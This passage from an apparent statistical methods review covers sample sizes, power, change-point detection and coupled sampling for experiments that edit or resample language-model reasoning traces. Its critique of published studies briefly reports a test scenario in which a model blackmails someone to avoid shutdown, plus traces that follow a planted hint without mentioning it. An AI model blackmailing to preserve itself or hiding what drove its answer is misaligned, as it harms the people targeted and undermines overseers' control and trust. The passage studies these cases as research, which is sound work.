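Each cut then had to pass two more checks. The first was their Beta-distribution test for a jump of more than ten points, applied to the stretches on either side of the cut. The second was that the data had to place the jump at a single step. They dropped about a quarter of the remaining cuts because a neighbouring step was almost as good a candidate. They kept 7,563 of 17,310 cuts.

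#### Comparison with testing each step

Du and colleagues simulated curves that were flat except for one jump and counted how often each method labelled exactly the right step. The step-by-step test checks whether the difference between two neighbouring prefixes exceeds ten points. The ranges cover the four combinations of model and thinking mode.

| Method | Finds a 15-point jump | 20-point jump | 30-point jump | Flat curves with a false label |
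|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in the value curve | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Each step at the 5% level | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Each step, with Benjamini–Hochberg | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

Loosening the step-by-step test until it had as much power as the cuts produced false labels on about half of the flat curves. The simulation favours the new method, because the curves have exactly the shape the method assumes. It also puts Benjamini–Hochberg at a disadvantage. That procedure's limits become more lenient only when several positions have small p-values, so with a single real jump in the trace it is hardly better than Bonferroni. But these advantages are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 73% against 4.8%.

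Real traces come with no list of the steps that matter, so Du and colleagues checked whether each method gave consistent results. They split the 50 continuations at each prefix into two halves, selected steps on one half and measured them again on the other. Of the steps selected by cuts, 97–99% met the same criterion on the second half, compared with only 10–36% of those flagged by the step-by-step test. For the flagged steps, the direction of the effect agreed in just 51–69% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Their effects shrank to 15–59% of their original size, which directly measures the exaggeration described above, while the effects found by cuts kept 93–98% of theirs.

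The two methods mostly agree about large jumps. For 86% to 93% of the consequential steps, the step-by-step test flagged the same step or one next to it. The test also raised many flags elsewhere, and its total was three to ten times the number of consequential steps. The stretches that the cuts treated as flat had only 1.17 times as many flags as noise alone would produce. The test did worse on thinking-mode traces because they have hundreds of steps, and about 10% of its flags there replicated.

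The flags in this comparison appear not to be corrected for multiple testing. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have removed most of them, and the few that remained would probably have replicated much more often.

#### Where gradual change misleads it

Some value curves climb gradually, with no single decisive step. In simulations, Du and colleagues' method labelled a step as consequential in 81% of climbs spread over five steps and 67% of climbs spread over ten. They consider this its main failure. Their split-half check can't reveal it, because both halves come from the same curve and show the same climb.

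They looked for signs of the problem in the real traces. A trend test was positive in 11–15% of the stretches assumed to be flat, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Several small jumps in the same direction, a pattern that a climb tends to produce, appeared in 4–13% of the curves for the recorded answer, most often in thinking mode. They estimate that 0.2% of their labels are false, but this estimate depends on the stretches being flat, so the true figure is probably higher.

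Bigelow and colleagues had earlier used a model that lets each segment slope, so it can fit a gradual change without adding a jump. They summarized the answer distribution at each token by its distance from the distribution at the start, and accepted a change when, given the data, at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as none. They found changes in none of 30 questions about tracking coin flips, but in 63% of 30 questions about joining the last letters of names. Their test sets no minimum size for a jump, so a small but clear one would count.

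Du and colleagues' method also misses some real effects. Every stretch must contain at least two points, so the method never labels a step that moves the curve if the next step undoes the change. The same rule excludes the checking script, because the model answers straight after the script's output. At most one point on the curve follows the script, however many continuations the experimenter draws.

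### Separate edits have no common curve

The method works for resampling because each prefix extends the one before it. The share measured after step 10 is also the share before step 11, and if step 11 has no effect, the true share after it is the same. The method can therefore combine samples from neighbouring points.

Separate edits, such as paraphrases, inserted errors and steps removed from the middle of a trace, are different because no edited text continues another. Step 10 might be a remark that the model can do without, and step 11 the formula that everything later depends on. Deleting step 10 and deleting step 11 therefore need not have similar flip rates, and averaging over them would obscure the one effect that the experimenter is looking for.

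Corrections for separate tests are appropriate for edits like these. Holm suits a claim that one named step determined the answer, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of candidates for a second round of sampling. If each edit has its own unedited arm, the tests within a trace are independent and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies in full.

The unedited arms start from successive prefixes of the original trace, so their flip rates form a single curve across positions. Where that curve is flat, the experimenter could pool neighbouring controls to estimate the no-edit flip rate more precisely. The edits at those positions would then share a control, so their estimated effects would be positively correlated. If the curve only looked flat, pooling would bias all of them.

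## Deciding how many samples are needed

With 100 continuations per arm, the checking-script experiment measured an excess flip rate of 14 points (p ≈ 0.03). If the true excess is 14 points, an identical repeat would reach p < 0.05 only about 60% of the time. For the usual power of 80%, the experimenter needs about 154 continuations per arm.

### One edited position

Suppose both arms flip at a rate near p and have n continuations each. The gap between their flip rates then has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps scatter around the true effect δ, so 80% of them clear the threshold if δ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true effect must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

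n per arm ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z_α/2 + z_β)²/δ²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96 for the 5% level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of continuations.

Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect. The table shows this effect in percentage points for 80% power. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for 144 positions, the average number of sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces.

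| Continuations per arm | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 50%, corrected for 144 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 38 | 99 |
| 50 | 28 | 17 | 44 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 31 |
| 392 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 980 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Du and colleagues apply this formula to their own design. They report that comparing two prefixes with 50 continuations each can reliably detect a difference of 28 percentage points in the worst case, or about 17 when the base rate is 10%.

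The formula is rough when n is small. According to the first row, ten continuations per arm can detect a rise of 63 points, but a flip rate of 50% can't rise by more than 50 points. Ten continuations per arm can't reliably detect any increase from 50%, because even if the edit made every continuation flip, Fisher's exact test would give a significant result only 62% of the time.

At low flip rates, the formula underestimates how many samples are needed to detect an increase, because it assumes that both arms are equally noisy. In fact, a flip rate becomes noisier as it rises towards 50%. To correct this, the experimenter can replace 2p(1 − p) with p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where q is the edited flip rate. With 50 continuations per arm, the smallest detectable rise from 10% is then about 22 points instead of 17. The figure of 154 for the checking script comes from this corrected formula, with p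 = 0.20 and q = 0.34.

When correcting for multiple tests, the number of continuations needed per position grows much more slowly than the number of positions tested. With 144 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 3.58, so detecting a 10-point effect takes about 980 continuations per arm instead of 392, or 2.5 times as many. But resampling from all 145 prefixes of such a trace would take about 142,000 continuations, or roughly 300 million tokens if each continuation is half the length of an average 4,208-token trace. Few experimenters will generate that many tokens to study one trace, so they need a second round of sampling at selected positions or a method that pools neighbouring prefixes.

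### More problems or more continuations

For a claim about problems in general, the experimenter has to choose both the number of problems, N, and the number of continuations per arm on each problem, K. The variance of the mean effect is (τ² + 2w/K)/N, where τ is the spread of the true effects between problems and w is the sampling variance within a problem. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors again gives

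N = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(τ² + 2w/K)/δ².

Miller derives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions. In one of his examples, 198 questions with one answer each can detect a difference of 13.2 points, and ten answers each bring this down to 7.5. (His stated assumptions imply a variance between questions of 1/12, not the 1/9 that he uses, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8.)

In the invented study of 40 problems, τ was 0.15, w was 0.12 and K was 10. The study had only about 40% power to detect a true mean effect of 6 points. The table shows what 80% power would require. The last column assumes that preparing each problem takes as many resources as generating 20 continuations.

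| Continuations per arm on each problem | Problems needed | Total continuations | Total cost, in continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | 1,144 | 12,584 |
| 5 | 154 | 1,540 | 4,620 |
| 10 | 102 | 2,040 | 4,080 |
| 20 | 76 | 3,040 | 4,560 |
| No limit | 50 | No limit | No limit |

If adding problems takes no extra work, one continuation per arm is the most efficient choice. Going from one continuation to 20 cuts the number of problems needed by 87% but nearly triples the total number of continuations.

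New problems are rarely free. The experimenter has to generate an original trace, find a checking step in it, write the edit and make sure that the result still reads sensibly. If this work costs as much as c continuations per problem, the cheapest choice is

K = √(c × w/τ²).

This gives about 10 for c = 20 and about 23 for c = 100. The minimum is fairly flat, so a rough estimate of c is enough. A study also needs at least two continuations per arm on some problems, because with only one it cannot separate τ from w.

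Sampling many continuations from a few problems is the right choice when the claim concerns only those problems. Detecting a mean effect of 6 points then takes about 523 continuations per arm in total, however the experimenter divides them among the problems. A company that runs the same 40 jobs every night could use about 13 per arm on each job. A researcher who wants to explain one trace, or find the decisive step in it, needs many continuations from that trace, and continuations from other problems can't replace them.

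An experimenter with only 40 suitable problems can't reach 80% power for a general effect of 6 points, however many continuations she samples, because at least 50 are needed, as the table's last row shows. With unlimited continuations, the smallest effect she can detect with 40 problems is about 6.6 points. She can accept that limit or narrow her claim to the problems she has.

The value of τ also depends on how she expects the effect to vary across problems. A mean effect of 6 points could come from an effect of 60 points on one problem in ten and no effect on the rest. In that case τ is 0.18, and with ten continuations per arm she would need about 123 problems instead of 102.

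### From a pilot to a plan

All of these formulas require estimates of p, τ and w, which have to come from earlier data or a pilot study. Miller notes that separating the two kinds of variance requires data with many samples per question. If the questions come in related groups, he recommends drawing whole groups for the pilot, so that the pilot data capture the correlation within them.

Small pilots give poor estimates of variance. With ten problems, the estimated variance of the per-problem differences is typically off by about 47%, and so is the number of problems calculated from it. A cautious experimenter can plan with an upper limit on the variance instead. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, multiplying the ten-problem estimate by 1.67 gives a limit that exceeds the true variance in 80% of pilots.

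The effect size used to plan the main study should not come from the pilot. Suppose the first checking-script experiment was a pilot, and the experimenter planned the main study around its measured effect of 14 points, using 154 continuations per arm. If the true effect is 9 points, as measured in the larger follow-up, the main study would have only about 45% power.

She should choose δ as the smallest effect that would matter. For the company, that might be the rise in changed answers at which errors cost more than removing checks saves. For a claim about reasoning, Du and colleagues set the limit at ten points. Any such limit is partly a judgement, but choosing it before the main study prevents the results from influencing it.

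Simulation is the best way to check a plan, because it covers details that the formulas ignore, such as small counts, unequal numbers of continuations and corrections for multiple tests:

1. Give each simulated problem a no-edit flip rate, using the spread found in the pilot.
2. Give each problem an effect, with mean δ and spread τ, and keep the resulting rates between 0% and 100%.
3. Draw K flips or non-flips in each arm, and drop some continuations if the real study will lose some to the token limit.
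4. Run the exact analysis planned for the real data.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and count the significant results.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The experimenter should run the simulation again with a mean effect of zero but the same spread τ, to check that about 5% of the results are significant. She also shouldn't copy the pilot's flip rates directly into the simulation, because sampling noise exaggerates their spread. Fitting a Beta distribution that allows for the noise avoids the problem.

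Chandrahas's evalci library calculates power for comparing two models, either by formula or by simulation. The simulation has one setting for how strongly shared difficulty links the two models' results. The paper calls this setting a simplified control that gives only indicative answers. An answer-flip study with several continuations per problem will usually need its own simulation, but the steps above take only a few dozen lines of code.

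The experimenter also has to decide in advance when to stop sampling. If they test the data after each fifth of the sample and stop at the first p < 0.05, an edit with no effect produces a "significant" result about 14% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, this rises to about 19%. Extending a study because p came out at 0.07 also raises the false-positive rate. The simplest rule is to draw the planned number of continuations and test once.

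### Getting more power from the same budget

#### One unedited arm for several edits

Suppose the experimenter wants to test four edits at the same position. With a separate control for each edit and 100 continuations per arm, she needs 800 continuations. At a flip rate of 50%, each comparison can detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

All four edits can instead share one unedited arm. Every comparison uses that arm, so it should be larger than the others. For m edits, the most efficient size is √m times that of an edited arm, which here is about 267 unedited continuations and 133 for each edit. The total is still 800, but each comparison can now detect a difference of about 15 points. The drawback is that the four estimates are no longer independent.

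#### Stopping early without extra false positives

A sequential test lets the experimenter look at the data early while keeping the false positive rate at 5%. In a simple version, Pocock's method, she looks once at the halfway point and once at the end, and calls the result significant if the p-value is below 0.029 at either look. To keep 80% power for a 10-point effect at p = 50%, she has to raise the maximum sample from 392 to about 435 continuations per arm. If the effect is real, she often stops halfway, and the average sample falls to about 334 per arm. If the edit has no effect, she almost always uses all 435.

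Another method lets the experimenter check the results after every pair of continuations. She draws one edited and one unedited continuation at a time and keeps a score that starts at 1. She multiplies the score by 1.3 when only the edited continuation flips and by 0.7 when only the unedited one flips, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the edit has no effect, both changes are equally likely and the average score remains 1. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so she can stop and declare an increase in flips as soon as it does.

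If the true flip rates in the checking-script example are 20% and 34%, the score reaches 20 after about 125 pairs on average. A fixed one-sided test needs about 121 continuations per arm for 80% power, so the method doesn't save much in a typical run. Its advantage is that the experimenter can keep going when the evidence is unclear. She has to fix the multipliers in advance and set a maximum number of pairs, because the score may never reach 20. To test for changes in either direction, she can keep a second score with the multipliers swapped and require at least one of the two scores to reach 40.

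Stopping early also exaggerates the measured effect, because sampling is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. Estimating the effect from fresh continuations avoids this.

#### Spending more where it helps most

An experimenter studying many positions can also sample some more often than others. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this when training agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. At a saved decision, they run the agent's chosen action and an alternative, let the same model finish both, and compare the final scores. Doing this for every decision would take too much compute, so a separate predictor estimates each decision's effect and the software replays a random selection.

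If the predicted effect is *d*, the measured difference is *D* and the chance of selection was *q*, their estimate is *d* for a decision that they did not replay and

*d* + (*D* − *d*)/*q*

for one that they did. Dividing by *q* compensates for the decisions left out, so the estimate is right on average even when the predictor is poor. This works only if the researchers fix the prediction before seeing the replay and record the selection probability they actually used. A flip study could estimate the average effect over a trace in the same way without sampling every position.

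Rarely selected decisions make the estimate noisy. If *q* is 0.05 and the predicted effect is zero, a single difference of 1 counts as 20. Meng and colleagues found that, with 0.05 as the lowest allowed probability, 1% of decisions carried about 26% of the total weight in the training signal.

They directed replays towards decisions where errors would affect training most and where a replay took little compute. In an artificial environment with known true effects, this lowered the squared error of the training signal by about 7% compared with uniform sampling, but the error of the effect estimates themselves was slightly higher (0.0666 against 0.0649). An adaptive rule therefore improves the quantity it was designed for and may make others worse. An experimenter who wants a list of decisive steps would want extra continuations at positions with borderline results, while one estimating an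 average over the trace would want them where the answers vary most.

### Sharing random numbers between the arms

Much of the noise in a flip experiment comes from different random draws in the two arms. If an edited and an unedited continuation use the same random numbers, some of this noise may cancel. For a pair of continuations,

variance of the difference = variance of edited + variance of unedited − 2 × covariance.

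The covariance between the two arms' outcomes is zero when continuations are drawn independently from fixed prefixes. A positive covariance reduces the number of continuations needed, and a negative one increases it. When the two arms have equal variance, a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes reduces the number needed by 30%.

#### How the coupling works

The usual way to couple two continuations is the Gumbel-max method. For each possible next token, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total, which selects every token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To couple the continuations, the software uses the same Gumbel numbers for both at each step. Each continuation on its own still follows the model's usual sampling distribution,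 so coupling leaves both flip rates unchanged on average.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain why reusing the same random numbers keeps texts similar. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the random numbers select A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the same random numbers always select A again. A different token can be selected only if its probability has risen relative to A's.

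Coupling helps most when the model answers immediately. If there are two possible answers and the edit raises the flip rate from 20% to 34%, independent pairs disagree 40% of the time, with differences in both directions. Coupled pairs disagree only 14% of the time, and always because the edited answer flipped. The exact McNemar test then needs about 55 pairs for 80% power, compared with 154 continuations per arm for independent draws. But when a model answers immediately, the experimenter can usually read the answer probabilities directly and doesn't need to sample.

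*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coupling reduces the number of samples needed to compare different models. Two small Llama models gave single-letter answers to computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models with the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones.

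A flip experiment uses the same model in both arms, which should help keep their outputs correlated. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also report similar results on GSM8K and HumanEval, which are not multiple-choice tests. These results do not show how much correlation would remain after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

#### Why it may fade

Coupling works token by token, so it depends on the two texts staying aligned. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical, but the one after that began to differ. In the original, the treasure vanished and the captain lost everything, while in the new version she wished for her lost love and got him back. The new name had shifted the token probabilities enough to change one token choice, which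 then changed later ones.

After such a split, the same random numbers apply to different words. If one text has one extra token, every later number is used at a different point in the sentence. The two continuations can still reach the same answer, but mostly because that answer is likely from either prefix, and independent draws would also agree for that reason.

Chatzi and colleagues replaced a random token in responses to 2,000 chat prompts, once in the first half and once in the second. On average, text regenerated with the original random numbers stayed closer to the original than text regenerated with new ones. However, they measured closeness by counting edits between the texts, and they had asked for short responses. Similar wording in a short response is weak evidence that final answers will be correlated after a long chain of thought.

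The theoretical guarantee doesn't hold under top-p sampling, which most reasoning studies use, because an edit can change which tokens can be sampled. In the same experiment, coupling still kept texts more similar under top-p. Numerical noise can also make two coupled runs diverge, so batch-invariant software helps.

#### Coupling in tool-using agents

Meng and colleagues couple whole replays that use tools. They save the tools' state before a decision, including counters, the search index and random number generators, and restore it once for each branch. Both branches then draw on the same stream of random numbers. They tested the restoration 20,480 times on one set of questions and 19,456 times on another, and found no mismatch in the saved state or the next tool output.

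They measured the covariance between branches when choosing how to couple them but do not report its value. Their only published comparison is of the trained agents, whose final score on MuSiQue was 36.82% with coupling and 36.66% with independent random numbers. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which is more than one point. The result gives no reason to expect a large benefit from coupling, though it doesn't rule out a reduction in noise in individual comparisons, since training averages over many of them.

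#### Using it in a flip experiment

The experimenter can measure the benefit of coupling in her pilot. She starts one edited and one unedited continuation from the same seed at the cut, repeats this with new seeds, and calculates the correlation between the paired outcomes. With 50 pairs and a true correlation near zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so a small pilot can't distinguish a modest gain from none. Coupling takes almost no extra computation, but it helps only if she analyses the results as pairs.

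The shared random numbers have to begin at the first new token. Restarting with the original run's seed would misalign them, because that run had already used some of its numbers on tokens that are now in the prefix. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by storing the state of the random number generator at every token.

When nobody stored the random numbers used in sampling, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers a plausible set from the text, to estimate what that particular run would have said after the edit. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the inferred numbers always make the observed token more likely in the new text. The resulting continuations therefore tend to resemble the original, and comparing their flip rate with an independently sampled no-edit rate would understate the effect of the edit. To estimate a flip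 rate, the experimenter should use fresh random numbers in both arms.

In a study of many problems, coupling reduces only the sampling noise. With ten continuations per arm and a correlation of 0.3, the number of problems needed in the earlier example falls from 102 to 86, and no amount of coupling brings it below 50.

### Showing that an edit makes little difference

A non-significant result can't support a claim of no effect, and no finite sample can prove that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that the effect is smaller than a chosen margin, such as 10 percentage points in either direction.

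The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as the margin. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the excess flip rate and claims equivalence if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.

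In the checking-script example, 25 of 100 answers flipped when the script was reworded, compared with 20 of 100 without an edit. The difference is not significant, but its 90% interval runs from about −5 to +15 points, so the experimenter can't claim that the rewording changed the flip rate by less than 10 points.

She was unlikely to be able to make that claim with 100 continuations per arm. At a flip rate of 20%, the interval extends about 9.3 points on either side, so the test passes only if both arms have the same number of flips. That happens about 7% of the time even when the edit has no effect. For a true effect of zero and a margin of Δ, the sample size is

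n per arm ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β/2)²/Δ²,

where z_α is 1.645 and z_β/2 is 1.28 for 80% power.

| Margin | No-edit flip rate 20% | No-edit flip rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 274 per arm | 428 per arm |
| 5 points | 1,096 per arm | 1,713 per arm |

If the true effect is not exactly zero, the study needs more continuations, because the estimate starts closer to one edge of the margin.

Often only a change in one direction matters. The company that wants to remove checks from its agent's history needs to show only that the flip rate does not rise by more than the margin, since a fall would be welcome. It can run a single one-sided test, which takes about 198 continuations per arm for a margin of 10 points at a flip rate of 20%.

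For a claim about problems in general, the interval must account for variation between problems. With τ = 0.15, w = 0.12 and ten continuations per arm, showing that the mean effect is within 6 points of zero requires about 111 problems. A mean near zero can still hide large effects in opposite directions, so the experimenter should report the estimated spread τ alongside the mean.

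## What the samples in published studies can support

Researchers with a fixed budget can draw many continuations from a few problems or a few continuations from many, and published studies have done both. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. sampled heavily from a handful of prompts, while von Recum et al. spread their samples over hundreds of problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak et al. (2026) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, and counted the pairs on which a model tended to give the same answer both times. They edited no traces, but their counts raise the same statistical problems as flip rates.

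The last two columns of the table are calculated from each study's design, using the earlier formulas for 80% power with no correction for multiple tests. They are not the papers' own figures.

| Study | What changes | Samples | Problems | Compared with | Detectable at one position or question | Detectable on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence | 100 per sentence | 10 (20 traces) | Continuations that keep the sentence | 24 points | About one standard deviation between problems |
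| Macar and colleagues, blackmail study | One idea, until it stays out | 100 per sentence | 1 scenario (20 traces per model) | Continuations that keep the sentence | 24 points or more | Nothing beyond the scenario |
| von Recum and colleagues, mathematics | Seven edits at five positions | 8 per edit and position | 600 | Other edits | 70 points | About 2 points |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Order of the question | 10 per question | 4,834 pairs | The reversed question | 63 points | About 2 points between models |

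### One sentence or a type of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues ran 1,000 problems ten times each to find ten with mixed results. They sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of their 20 traces, about 288,000 in total.

In the arm without the sentence, the model writes a replacement, and a filter drops replacements that mean nearly the same as the original. The threshold is the median similarity, so about half of them pass. Comparing 50 continuations with 100 can detect a change of about 24 points when the answer's probability is near 50%. Far fewer replacements pass if the model is nearly certain what to write next, and Du and colleagues also raise this objection. If only ten pass, the smallest detectable change is about 46 points.

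Plots of two traces mark significant rises and falls in accuracy, but the main text does not include the name of the test or a correction for multiple comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction for 144 sentences, a comparison of two full sets of 100 continuations can reliably detect only changes of 31 percentage points or more. Large jumps in such a plot are believable, but many small jumps could be noise.

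Averages by sentence type are more reliable than estimates for single sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty changed the distribution of answers more than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. Planning sentences make up 15.5% of the total, or roughly 450 across the 20 traces, so the random errors in their individual estimates mostly cancel in the average.

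The upward bias in KL divergence doesn't cancel, but it probably makes the reported difference smaller. Replacements for calculations tend to repeat the original, so the filter leaves fewer of them. With five possible answers, noise alone would give an average divergence of about 0.12 if 20 continuations pass and 0.045 if 80 do. The bias should therefore make calculations look more important than they are, yet they still came out lower.

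The number of problems is the main limit on these averages. With ten problems, the difference between two types of sentence has to be about as large as its own standard deviation across problems to be detected reliably. Counting the 20 traces as independent would put that threshold at two thirds of a standard deviation. Ten problems are still enough to detect a very consistent difference. If planning sentences had the larger effect in all ten, the sign-flip test would give p = 0.002. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a second model. That model answered the same ten questions, so the repeat supports a claim about other models but provides no evidence about other problems.

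A second result in the paper shows how noisy measurements can agree in aggregate. Bogdan and colleagues estimated the effect of each sentence on each later one, both by resampling and by blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentence. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.20 on average, which the researchers attributed partly to sampling noise, but the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

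The same number of continuations could have covered 100 problems with ten continuations per sentence, which would have made the averages by type far more general. But with so few continuations per sentence, the noise in a KL divergence would have been about ten times as large, so using that statistic more or less required many continuations per sentence.

### Ideas that come back

The next paper from the same group, by Macar and colleagues, addresses a weakness of the first. If a model drops an idea at one sentence and writes it again three sentences later, the original sentence looks unimportant even when the idea is essential. They therefore resample each time the idea returns, until it stays away, and define the idea's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. They then compute the divergence using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

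One study applied a revised measure of sentence importance to a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and removing them had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Under the original measure, every type of sentence had roughly equal importance.

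The reported divergences are surprisingly small. With 100 continuations per arm and two outcomes that both occur often, sampling noise alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01. Either nearly all the continuations had the same outcome, or the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. Readers need to know which before interpreting a value of 0.001.

The new filter also introduces a possible bias, because it selects on text that the model writes after the edit. A continuation that leads to a polite email is unlikely to mention the victim's affair, so continuations that never mention it may contain less blackmail even if the deleted sentence had no influence. The original filter checks only the replacement sentence, so it is less prone to this bias. With either filter, the result can't be generalized beyond the scenario, because all 20 traces for each model answer the same prompt.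 Macar and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to "these scenarios".

The experiment comparing handwritten insertions with ones the model generated itself used the five positions with the highest measured importance in each trace. Choosing positions this way favours those where noise inflated the estimate, but the paper reports similar results at random positions. It also classifies what happened in the text around each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of the model's own sentences had no local effect, compared with 24.5% of the handwritten ones. About 130 independent insertions of each kind would be enough to detect that gap. The model's own sentences changed its plan 67.4% of the time and the handwritten ones 64.7%, a gap that would take about 4,800 insertions of each kind to detect.

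#### Effects spread over a whole trace

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows why a trace may have no single sentence that stands out. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint ("A professor thinks the answer is (B)") made a model more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually. If a rise of 30 percentage points is spread evenly over 30 sentences, each adds one point, and detecting one such step would take about 39,000 continuations per arm.

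Part of this rise would occur without any hint, because a trace that ends in answer B generally makes B more likely as it goes on. Isolating the hint's influence requires comparing this rise with the rise in unhinted traces that also ended in B.

A study of bias in hiring used many traces and few resamples per sentence, the reverse of the usual design. It generated 500 traces for each combination of four candidate names and eight résumés, and resampled only once from each sentence. It then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and measured the average change in the rate of "yes" after a sentence from each cluster. One continuation provides almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but a cluster of 1,000 sentences is enough to detect an average change of about 6 percentage points. Averaging works here because signed changes average zero when there is no effect,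 whereas divergences do not. The study used only résumés on which the model's decisions varied, so the results provide little evidence about clear-cut candidates.

### Eight continuations on 600 problems

Von Recum and colleagues drew eight continuations for each combination of edit and position, or 280 per problem for each model. Across nine models and three subjects (mathematics, science and logic), they drew about 2.9 million continuations.

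Eight continuations are too few to show whether an edit mattered on one problem. Even if the unedited answer never changes, the edit has to flip about 70% of answers to give a significant result 80% of the time. Averages across problems are much more precise. For the smallest model on the 600 mathematics problems, the study can detect a difference of about 2 points between two edits, assuming that results on the same problem are correlated at 0.3 and that the true difference varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points.

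The paper's detailed tables give each average with a "±" figure that readers could easily mistake for a margin of error. In the entry 0.851 ± 0.356, for example, 0.356 is √(0.851 × 0.149), the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which does not shrink as the number of continuations grows. The standard error of that average is between 0.5 percentage points, if all 4,800 continuations were independent, and 1.5 points, if the eight on each problem always agreed.

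#### The missing baseline

Von Recum and colleagues compare edited traces with unedited ones for expressions of doubt and length, but their mathematics results for correctness list only the seven edits, with no unedited rerun. They kept only problems that every model had solved, so that any errors would come from the edits. They also removed many problems that shared a common answer, to make guessing less likely to succeed.

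The closest thing to a control is the mildest edit, a correct step written by another model. It is the table's baseline for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model. The shortfalls are differences calculated from the paper's averages.

| Edit | Accuracy, edit at 10% of the trace | Accuracy, edit at 90% | Shortfall at 10% | Shortfall at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 85.1% | 96.2% | – | – |
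| False fact | 82.9% | 93.7% | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Wrong step | 81.6% | 93.3% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Random characters | 80.2% | 92.8% | 4.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Paraphrase | 79.1% | 94.5% | 6.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Start of an unrelated topic | 82.5% | 87.4% | 2.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 83.1% | 12.1 points | 13.1 points |

Accuracy is higher after a late edit in every row, which is the basis for the paper's finding that early edits do more damage. But even for the correct step, accuracy is 11 points higher when the edit comes late, as expected if the no-edit flip rate falls along the trace. After subtracting the baseline, only the paraphrase does clearly more damage when it comes early. The false fact, the wrong step and the Wikipedia paragraph do about the same damage at both positions, and the unrelated topic does more damage when it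 comes late.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy after an edit at 10% of the trace was 93.3% with the correct step, 93.3% with the Wikipedia paragraph and 94.5% with the false fact. Since the correct step led to at least as many errors as the false fact, the false fact is unlikely to have caused the errors that followed it. Those errors could come from sampling noise or from the disturbance that any inserted text causes, and an unedited arm would have separated these explanations. Adding an unedited arm at each of the five positions would have taken 40 more continuations per problem, an increase of one seventh.

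The largest effects don't depend on this baseline. Paraphrasing the first tenth of the trace left accuracy 6 to 19 points below the correct-step baseline in six of the nine models, and less than 1 point below it in the other three. The unrelated topic cut EXAONE-Deep-32B's accuracy to 48.7%, compared with 99.6% after the correct step. The larger gaps would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons across all 315 combinations of model, edit and position in mathematics. The results also show that an average over models can hide differences in which edits each model fails on.

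#### The same condition twice

One condition seems to appear twice in the paper, which allows a rough check on the precision of its results. In the main logic results, the smallest model answered correctly 58.9% of the time after one wrong step 30% of the way through the trace. In a separate experiment with up to five wrong steps, its accuracy after the first was 63.4%. Each figure should be based on 2,608 continuations from the same 326 problems, and the gap is more than three times its standard error even if every continuation was independent. For the other eight models, accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points between the two experiments, but all nine models scored higher in the second.

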